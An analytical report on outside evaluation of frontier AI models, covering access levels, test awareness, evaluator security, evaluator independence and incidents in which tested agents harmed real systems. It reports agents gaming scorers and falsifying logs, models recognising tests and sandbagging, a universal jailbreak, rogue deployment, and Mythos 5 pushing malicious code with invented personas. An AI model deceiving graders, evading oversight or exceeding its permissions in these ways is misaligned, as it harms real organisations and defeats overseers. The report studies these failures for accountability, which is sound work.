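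These are good reasons not to refer everyone who alarms a reviewer to the police, but they give weaker support to the threshold OpenAI used in June 2025, which the company has since relaxed. OpenAI now sends the most serious cases to a further investigation with structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. This lets it consider more cases carefully without referring them all.

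Geist would require companies to publish their escalation standards and their total referrals each year, and would judge a company by whether it followed its own process. That is a reasonable minimum, but a company can faithfully follow a bad process. By OpenAI's account, its reviewers applied the threshold correctly.

A Canadian bill introduced in June would adopt part of this approach. Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots* says that chatbot companies would have to be open about their reporting thresholds in crises. According to The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, they would have to disclose any criteria they have for escalating threats to the federal police. The article, which opposes the bill, predicts that this will encourage companies to hand over private chats that the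 police would otherwise need a judge's permission to see.

Publishing the number of referrals would not have exposed the Tumbler Ridge decision, because OpenAI made no referral. An inspector would also have to examine a sample of the cases that reviewers closed without a referral. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission with the power to conduct audits and inspections, and the commission could review these cases under strict confidentiality. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that the only people now examining these safety systems are those who profit from them.

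## What outside evaluators examine and what access they need

Outside evaluation ranges from biologists trying out an unreleased model to auditors checking a company's records against a written standard. What evaluators can find depends on the kind of work they do and how much access and time the company gives them.

### Five kinds of outside evaluation

Capability tests measure the best performance evaluators can get from a model. Evaluators usually need a version with weaker safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes tests that outside organisations ran on GPT-5, covering hacking, laboratory planning, deception and long unsupervised tasks. OpenAI gave the testers early versions of the model, some with fewer safeguards, and let several testers read its chain of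 thought.

In safeguard testing, evaluators try to get past the filters and refusals that stop users from using a model's dangerous abilities. They need access to the model with its safeguards switched on, in the form that customers will get. Evaluators can infer little about a model's safeguards from a good result in capability testing, or the reverse. Poor safeguards may not matter yet in a weak model, but a very capable model may be safe to release only if its safeguards withstand attack.

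In a methodology review, outsiders check the company's own experiments instead of running new ones. OpenAI chose this approach for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's staff had retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Few organisations outside the major developers could repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI showed reviewers its methods and results over several weeks and asked for recommendations.

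Reviewers can also assess a company's conclusions. METR did this for one section of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". For an earlier report, METR also saw evidence that Anthropic had not included. According to Anthropic, METR agreed with it about the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Reviewers who see only the finished report can't easily find missing facts, though they can still find bad arguments.

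Expert probing relies on specialists' judgement. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI asked biology experts to try scenarios of their own on a version that refuses nothing. The experts then scored how much the model would help a novice and someone with their own level of expertise. Experts can recognise advice that sounds right but would fail in a laboratory. They are less reliable at judging what a beginner could do with the model's advice, which evaluators can measure better by giving beginners the task.

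Auditors check a company against a stated standard and give an opinion on whether it complies. They might ask whether the company ran every test it promised, who approved the release and whether staff logged the incidents they saw. They need documents and interviews more than access to the model. A company with a weak standard could pass an audit and still release a dangerous model. OpenAI's account lists independent evaluations, methodology reviews and expert probing as its forms of outside assessment, and none of them is an audit in this sense.

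### How the setup changes the result

An agent's score depends partly on its harness, which is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control code that surround it during a test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators state which claim a test is meant to support and choose the harness accordingly. To compare two models, they should hold the harness and budget constant. To find out what one model can do, they should use the best setup a capable user could reasonably build. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest attack the expected adversary has the resources to carry out.

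An agent's budget can affect test results as much as its harness does. In one of AISI's hacking tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the result was a lower bound on the model's ability.

A low success rate can also be misleading without a price. Suppose an agent completes an attack in two tries out of 100, and each try costs $50. The expected cost of one success is

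$50 ÷ 0.02 = $2,500,

which many criminals could afford. OpenAI recommends that evaluators consider this figure as well as the success rate.

Scores can also be too high. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability. Task length is measured by how long a person would need. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. When people reviewed the runs, they found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tasks or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours.

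OpenAI lists other hazards that evaluators should check for, including refusals, unsolvable tasks, answers that appeared in the training data, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Evaluators need to read transcripts to find most of these, so they can't properly check a company's results if it shares only scores.

The playbook gives sound advice on measuring ability. However, OpenAI proposes its own coding tool, Codex, as an example of a fixed harness for comparing coding agents, and a harness built by one developer may suit that developer's models best. OpenAI also leaves open how outsiders should test whether a model is inclined to misbehave, and that testing requires the deepest access.

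### Model access, information and time

The EU Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define "appropriate". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) tries to make the term concrete by separating access to the model, information about it and time to test it.

With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read replies, sometimes including the chain of thought. With grey-box access, they can also see some of what happens inside the model, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token, and can fine-tune it (train it further on data they choose). With white-box access, they also have full use of the model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) and gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output).

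The information evaluators receive can cover training data, the settings of the released product, the company's own tests and its safeguards, and its depth also varies. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR could have checked this itself if it had received the full internal reports.

Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

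| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and replies, chain of thought, versions without safety training, filters on or off | Outline of training topics, system prompt, assertions about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, responses of the safety filters | Settings of the released product, detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
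| AL3 | Activations, gradients, custom training methods, the filters themselves | Detailed contents of training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the result |

They think these levels match the three standards in the Code: best practice, the state of the art and "more innovative" methods. They acknowledge that others could interpret the Code differently. They also had to rely on public information, which may not show all the access that companies give.

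Evaluations have often fallen short of AL1. For example, Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private).

Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing window. Suppose a forbidden answer would begin with a particular sequence of three tokens. The model gives the first a probability of 0.02, the second 0.1 once it has written the first, and the third 0.005 once it has written both. The chance that it writes all three is

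0.02 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. An evaluator who can see token probabilities can calculate this from a few queries. One who sees only replies would need about 300,000 of them, as with any failure this rare. But the shortcut works only for wording that the evaluator thinks to check, and a model can usually express the same answer in many ways.

More information doesn't help outside evaluators much when they have very little time, because they can't study hundreds of pages of test reports and run tests in three days.

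### One claim at five levels of access

Suppose a company says its new model cannot break into a well-defended corporate network without human help. Evaluators try to make it do so and never succeed. The table shows what they could reasonably conclude.

| Access | What the evaluators did | Conclusion they can support |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, three months | Retrained the model in several ways, examined its activations for signs of sandbagging and read the company's own transcripts | We found neither the ability nor any sign that the model was hiding it |
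| AL2, 20 business days | Fine-tuned the model on hacking tasks and built a harness for it | The model failed even after we trained it for the task |
| AL1, 20 business days | Tested a version without safeguards and read its chain of thought | The model failed with the best prompts and tools we could devise |
| Black-box, four days | Ran their existing tests, with no time to repair those that broke | The model failed our standard tests |
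| Released product only | Used the same product as any customer | The product did not do this for us, and may simply have refused |

None of these conclusions is as strong as saying that the model cannot do the task. The AL3 conclusion comes closest because evaluators have ruled out more of the other explanations for failure, such as a poor harness, a refusal or deliberate underperformance. Evaluators with access only to the released product have ruled out almost none of them.

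Time also limits how often evaluators can repeat a test. If a model would succeed in 5% of attempts, an evaluator who makes 20 attempts has about a 36% chance of seeing only failures. But an attacker who makes 50 attempts has about a 92% chance of at least one success.

A short test with limited access can give much stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. Even if the evaluators had only four days, one genuine break-in disproves the company's claim. They would still have to check that the network was built properly and that the answer hadn't been left where the model could find it.

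Some failures take longer to appear than any pre-release test is likely to last. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of its model Mythos Preview before letting staff use it widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviour appeared only after that review, while staff were using the model under monitoring. The institute concludes that companies should rely more on gradual release and live monitoring.

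However, longer windows can delay a release, and a company may change the model so much during 20 business days that the evaluators' results no longer apply to the version it sells. Giving evaluators successive versions, as OpenAI did with its model o3, would help keep the results relevant if they have time to repeat their most important tests on the last one.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well because it recognises the test, and extra time and better harnesses don't solve that problem. OpenAI reports that Apollo, while evaluating GPT-5.5, told the model in effect that a high score might lead the company to remove its abilities or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its chain of thought showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test. The figure was 0% when Apollo removed the incentive to underperform.

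Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, argues that black-box tests can no longer settle such questions. It begins with an experiment on o3 that Apollo ran with OpenAI. When the researchers deleted reasoning about being tested from the model's chain of thought, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Suspecting a test therefore changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could show this only because they could edit its reasoning.

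Apollo points out that a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic looked for this in Mythos Preview using tools that interpret the model's activations. It found signs of unwritten test awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned its suspicion in 0.8%. An evaluator who could read only the chain of thought would have missed most of this awareness.

Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have access to, at a minimum, the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, model versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. If a company can suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test, Apollo thinks outside evaluators should be able to do the same. More generally, it proposes that they get whatever access the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show they don't need it.

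There is strong evidence that test awareness distorts results but weaker evidence that white-box access fixes the problem, and much of that weaker evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. When Anthropic suppressed test awareness in two models, it found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. But interfering with a model's activations can change its behaviour for unrelated reasons, so evaluators would also have to suppress some irrelevant activity and compare the results. Tools that interpret activations can also be wrong. The proposal for equal access is still reasonable, because without it outsiders can't check a safety claim that rests on white-box tests.

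### The security case against deeper access

Companies have good reasons to hesitate before giving evaluators access. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that someone with token probabilities may be able to work out parts of a model's design. An evaluator with a version of the model that refuses nothing could misuse it or have it stolen. People who test models for several companies may unintentionally reveal one company's secrets to another. The developer's staff must also set up and supervise the access, often in the busiest weeks before a launch.

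*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) responds to these objections by dividing them into specific risks and rating how much each type of access contributes to each risk. The paper, written for the British defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, draws on the views of 39 experts. The table gives some of the ratings.

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Access that continues after it should have ended |
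|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | Not applicable |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | High |

Even ordinary prompting is rated high-risk in one column, so a company can't make itself safe just by refusing deeper access. "White-box access" is also too broad to accept or reject as a whole. Reading a model's internals is rated high-risk for theft mainly because someone could copy the weights. Much of that risk disappears if evaluators receive activations through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

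Fine-tuning is more contentious. Hurel and colleagues class it as a change to the model's internals, which they consider the riskiest type of access overall. Charnock and colleagues include it in AL2, which they think is unlikely to pose significant security risks. The two ratings differ partly because Hurel and colleagues' category also covers direct changes to a model's weights and safety controls. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers isolate fine-tuning from other systems. An evaluator working on a separate copy can't corrupt the version customers use, but a copy trained to be dangerous would still be a target for theft.

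Most of their other recommendations are ordinary computer security measures. Evaluators should have credentials that expire automatically, permission to see only what their task requires, and rules for deleting data. Developers should log what evaluators do. For the most sensitive work, evaluators could use secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer that limit what anyone can copy out.

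The ratings are expert judgements, not measured rates of theft or leakage, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They also count the types of access inconsistently, referring to six in one place and seven in another, while their full matrix has eight. The framework is still a better basis for negotiation than a general appeal to security, because a company that refuses a request can name the risk and the evaluator can propose a specific control.

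### Government testing agreements

The main government tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It has agreements with five developers, starting with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It later renegotiated those two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported. It added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

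The new agreements provide for testing before and after release and for joint security research, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware, which took the figure from the Commerce Department. PixelMind AI, crediting HPCwire, reports that the developers agreed to supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards and that CAISI can test in classified environments.

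Britain's AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". Hurel and colleagues report that it assessed 30 models from various developers between 2023 and 2025. Under its collaboration with Anthropic, AISI used simulated scenarios to test two released models and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs of misalignment.

The two institutes sometimes examine the same model. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it had given both of them early access to o3. The American institute tested cyber and biological capabilities, while the British institute's tests included cyber and chemical risks. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given both institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with design details and known weaknesses. This is more access than outside evaluators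 usually get.

The American agreements are voluntary too, so government testers rely on the developers' goodwill much as private ones do.

### Problems that outsiders found

When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI gave it a set of malicious cyber requests that the model was supposed to refuse. AISI's experts built a custom harness for the attack and found a universal jailbreak that worked on all of the requests, including in long agent tasks. OpenAI now cites the case as a reason to test safeguards against the strongest realistic adversary instead of simple prompts, but its playbook doesn't describe any repair to GPT-5.5's safeguards.

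The review of gpt-oss had a more direct effect. The outside reviewers identified gaps in OpenAI's experiment to find the worst that a malicious user could do with the model, and OpenAI changed its training procedure before finishing the experiment. It also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others, so readers can judge its reasons.

Companies sometimes find problems just by preparing for an outside review. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar cases and found three in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the access.

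Anthropic then agreed to an investigation by METR. While assembling transcripts to share, staff found a set that their automated search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company responded by widening its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

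Anthropic found the missing incident after METR's request for records made it check whether they were complete. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and let METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who could share confidential information (Anthropic). Access to records and employees is more useful than access to the model for finding out how a company missed something.

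### Break-ins at METR

Evaluators can also create risks, especially if they hold credentials that thieves want. In February 2026, METR (2026) described strict controls on its systems, including approved devices and phishing-resistant logins. The next month, attackers bypassed these controls through a researcher's personal server.

The researcher had no access to sensitive models but was running agents on the server, which held a key to METR's account for public models. A software flaw silently switched off the login page. Over three weeks, the attackers used the stolen key to spend about $600,000 in credits, according to METR (2026). METR was slow to notice because its normal work involves very heavy usage and many spurious error messages. The developer had also supplied the credits free, so there was no bill to alert METR.

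In May, a group of attackers probed METR's public systems, apparently for money and perhaps in search of unreleased models. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database containing some sensitive model outputs. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had some incidental contact with the same system, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read any private data.

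METR called both events near misses. It hired a security lead, separated its public websites from its internal systems, and added alerts for unusual spending. The events resulted from an exposed key and a misconfigured website, and neither involved white-box access. This supports Hurel and colleagues' view that companies and evaluators need good security at every access level.

### Tests that reached real people

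Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, built an exercise around a fictional company and told the models that they had no internet access. A misconfiguration gave them access, and the fictional company's name matched a real domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that this led models to consider attacking the real site in a small fraction of cases. In one test, an OpenAI model exploited a real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise (OpenAI, 2026).

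The same testing environment was involved in incidents with other developers' models. An evaluator that works for many companies can compare their models and notice shared weaknesses, but one error in its setup can affect all of them.

AISI's incident in July 2026 was more serious. AISI was testing seven models' hacking skills on a simulated network. It had deliberately allowed internet access, so that agents could download tools as a real attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs. In ten of them, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (21%), and the other was among the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

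In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. But AISI acknowledged that several cases came close to causing harm, and that preventing it depended on people being alert.

The behaviour began on July 25. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour. As at OpenAI, nobody had set up real-time monitoring for these evaluations. AISI told OpenAI about its model's part in the incident on August 3, six days after the discovery.

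AISI found several contributing causes. It hadn't told the agents how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible within the permitted bounds. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI also admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

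It now requires a specific justification for internet access, is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and checks that tasks can be solved as intended. OpenAI said it would review how it handles evaluators' requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and how quickly each side must tell the other about an incident. These changes don't have to make tests much less realistic. For example, an agent that needs to download tools can do so from an approved list of sites.

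On October 23, AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test at AISI in a simulated environment. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other developers' models, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case.

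A model's suspicion that it is being tested can mislead evaluators in both directions. In Apollo's experiment, o3 behaved better when its reasoning mentioned a test. Mythos 5 used the idea of a test to excuse an attack on real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it believes the situation is simulated. Otherwise, a developer could dismiss almost any bad result by citing the model's excuse.

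Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the same nine runs. The two organisations agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. If awareness explains the improvement, the newer models could still attack real people in situations that don't look like tests.

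## How independent outside evaluators are

Companies can influence outside evaluators in ways other than paying them. OpenAI paid no fee for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, but it limited what the investigators could examine and publish.

### Five questions about independence

"Independent" covers several separate arrangements. A reader can check each of them if the evaluator publishes its terms.

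1. Who chooses the evaluator? A company has reason to pick one it expects to be lenient, and an evaluator that wants more work knows this.
2. Who pays? Free use of models and early access can create the same pressure as a fee.
3. Who sets the scope? An evaluator can answer a narrow question honestly and still leave readers with a false impression of the company.
4. Who can edit or block the findings? It is easy to justify letting a company correct errors and protect trade secrets, but much harder to justify letting it approve the conclusions.
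5. Who can end the arrangement, and would anyone find out?

Independence in one respect doesn't make up for a lack of it in another. For example, an evaluator that accepts no payment still can't warn the public if the company can stop it from publishing.

### Two engagements by METR

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the outside evaluator METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and told METR how it used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

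The other engagement followed the breach. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days they spent on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

| Question | Assessment of four companies | Investigation of the breach |
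|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator? | METR ran the pilot, and each company decided whether to join | OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood in |
| Who paid? | METR's standard policy is to take no payment | No fee, but OpenAI supplied free use of its models, worth about $400,000 |
| Who set the scope? | METR designed the process, with input from the companies | OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions |
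| Who could edit or block the findings? | Companies could redact their own non-public information but could not block the report | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
| Who could end it? | A company could leave silently until it approved the use of its information | Each visit depended on OpenAI's invitation |

### What a silent exit hides

Under some earlier agreements, METR had to submit its evaluation reports to companies for approval. In the pilot, it sent them a draft for notice only, a week before publication, and made minor edits in response to their comments. This was a real gain in independence, but the right to leave silently reduced it.

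Suppose ten companies join an assessment and two of them have serious problems. One of the two reads the evaluator's private findings and withdraws. The public report now covers nine companies, one of which has a serious problem, so the rate looks like 11% when it is 20%. If both withdraw, the report shows no serious problems. Readers can't correct for this because they don't know how many companies started. Likewise, readers of METR's report, which names four companies, can't tell whether a fifth took part for a while.

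Medical journals deal with a similar problem by refusing to publish trials that researchers did not register in advance. An evaluator could likewise announce the participants before it starts, though that would probably discourage some companies from taking part. Publishing only the number of participants might still identify a company that withdrew, because there are so few frontier developers.

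The redactions are harder to judge. METR publicly noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced which redactions it challenged. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

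An evaluator shouldn't publish claims it can't defend, including flattering ones, but outsiders can't tell whether METR held flattering claims to that standard. The missing comparisons between companies are a bigger loss, because a regulator or large customer would want to know which of the four had the weakest monitoring. METR itself said the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

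### What the breach investigators could examine

Six of the investigators' seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was fair, since the test's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken into in the required way, but it was also convenient for OpenAI because the answer could shift some of the blame to the test.

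The agreement excluded some of the most important questions about the agents:

- whether the breach was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour

It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The period under review ran from June 26 to July 13, which left out the warning in late May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. The alerts of June 27 and July 5 fell within that period, but the investigators had no mandate to assess how staff handled them. They could therefore explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but not why OpenAI failed to prevent the attack.

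Even so, the investigators added to OpenAI's own account by finding that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) described this as a much larger operation than people had believed.

The investigators also gave a different motive for the attack than OpenAI did. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their test. But the investigators told Fortune that the agents already knew how to produce the answers by then, and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). This changes what OpenAI needs to fix. It could deal with agents that hunt for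 answers by keeping the answers out of reach, but agents that try to fool the scorer could undermine any test, including safety tests.

OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed had changed the logs its monitors used. But in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts, apparently as trials. Both statements could be true if the monitors relied on different records. The investigators could not settle the matter because their scope did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

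### Whether the terms were too narrow

Critics argued that the team was too small and the scope far too narrow for such a serious event. Some said a report shouldn't be called independent if the company under investigation can redact it and its authors need that company's goodwill for future access. They also pointed out that the investigators could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

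The investigators also had far too much material to read in six days, so they gave much of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues listed this reliance on the model as a limitation and said they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. A model from another company would have had less in common with the attackers, though OpenAI might have refused to send confidential transcripts to a competitor. An openly available model running on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided that problem.

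The investigators replied that it was very valuable to bring in outsiders early, while OpenAI was still working out what had happened. They said the staff they interviewed were forthcoming and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

The way the investigators' evidence grew supports them. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit, which began with about 80 selected transcripts. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they couldn't draw confident conclusions from such incomplete data, and OpenAI invited them back. After the second visit, they estimated that they had seen only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis, put the share at roughly 30%, and invited them a third time to study a set that covered a bit over 90%. They discovered the falsified records only after getting this fuller set.

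OpenAI could have refused and let the evaluators publish with a warning about missing data. But on July 29, before the first visit had properly begun, OpenAI (2026) had announced that METR and Redwood would publish their terms, scope and findings. This gave it a reason not to refuse, since people would have noticed if the arrangement had then ended. Announcing an arrangement publicly at the start takes little effort and makes it harder for a company to leave quietly.

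The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, also worried that developers might stop inviting outsiders to study serious incidents. They wrote that this concern affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions. Their account of the agents' behaviour deserves a good deal of trust, partly because it is more worrying than OpenAI's. It is not evidence that OpenAI managed the incident well, because the investigators were not allowed to examine how OpenAI managed it.

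### The experiment in Gujarat

Nobody has run an experiment on the independence of AI evaluators, but economists have run one on environmental auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes their experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Plants there that were likely to pollute heavily had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which each plant chose and paid.

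The researchers took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years. The rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers went back to some of the plants and repeated the measurements, a procedure known as a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

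Under the old rules, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit, regardless of the actual level. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), while the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and were more honest under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

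Pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the worst polluters accounting for most of the drop. If pollution followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a plant from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile. The drop was modest, but it came from changing only how the auditors worked, while the pollution limits stayed the same.

The experiment introduced the four parts together, so it can't show exactly how much each contributed. Gujarat later adopted random assignment for its audit scheme.

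### What would transfer to AI

Central payment would be the easiest arrangement to transfer to AI. Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their spending on computing, and the fund would pay the evaluators. But METR already works without fees, and the pressure it describes comes from its need for access and good relations. A central fund would do little to reduce that pressure unless developers also had to give access to whichever evaluator the fund sent.

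Random assignment is harder with so few qualified evaluators. Suppose only four organisations can assess a frontier model's hacking abilities. If one is testing a rival's unreleased model and another employs several of the company's former staff, two are left. Choosing randomly between those two still helps because the company can't reject the stricter one. The point of the lottery in Gujarat was to take the choice of auditor away from the plants, and a public body could also do that with a simple rota.

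Another problem is that the field is small, so evaluators do many jobs for the same clients. In September and October 2026, METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, gave evidence to the US Senate about the OpenAI breach and reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. It had also agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents. Even if one of these jobs were assigned by lottery, an evaluator who wrote a harsh report could still lose the others. The Gujarat result is encouraging because some auditors became more honest under the new rules even though they still depended on plants for other work.

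Back-checks might be the most useful of the four parts. A second evaluator could repeat a random sample of the first one's tests on the same version of the model. Suppose the first evaluator has misreported ten results and the second repeats each test with a probability of 20%. The chance that it repeats none of the ten is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11,

so it has an 89% chance of checking at least one of them. The developer would have to preserve the model version and the test environment, which it should be doing for incident investigations anyway. Repeating a test works better for scores than for judgements. Two honest experts can disagree about whether a transcript shows deception, and a back-check can't establish which of them is right.

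AI evaluation lacks two conditions that were present in Gujarat. Auditors there compared a plant's pollution with a legal limit, but no law sets an equivalent limit for how often an AI agent may exceed its permissions. Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants, which gave the worst polluters a reason to clean up once auditors stopped covering for them. More honest evaluations of AI companies might have much less effect if nobody has to act on the results.

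There is also no evidence that AI evaluators invent results as Gujarat's auditors did. METR describes subtler problems, such as an evaluator leaving out an awkward detail or not pressing a company over a redaction. Back-checks are not good at finding these problems, because every published number could be correct.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed a two-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI in general. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed to four layers of protection:

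1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking or entering systems unexpectedly.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

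The fourth layer deals fairly well with one of the questions about independence, which is whom the auditor reports to. If an auditor reports only to the managers who run the controls, its findings may go no further. A board committee that receives them can at least ask why nobody acted on them.

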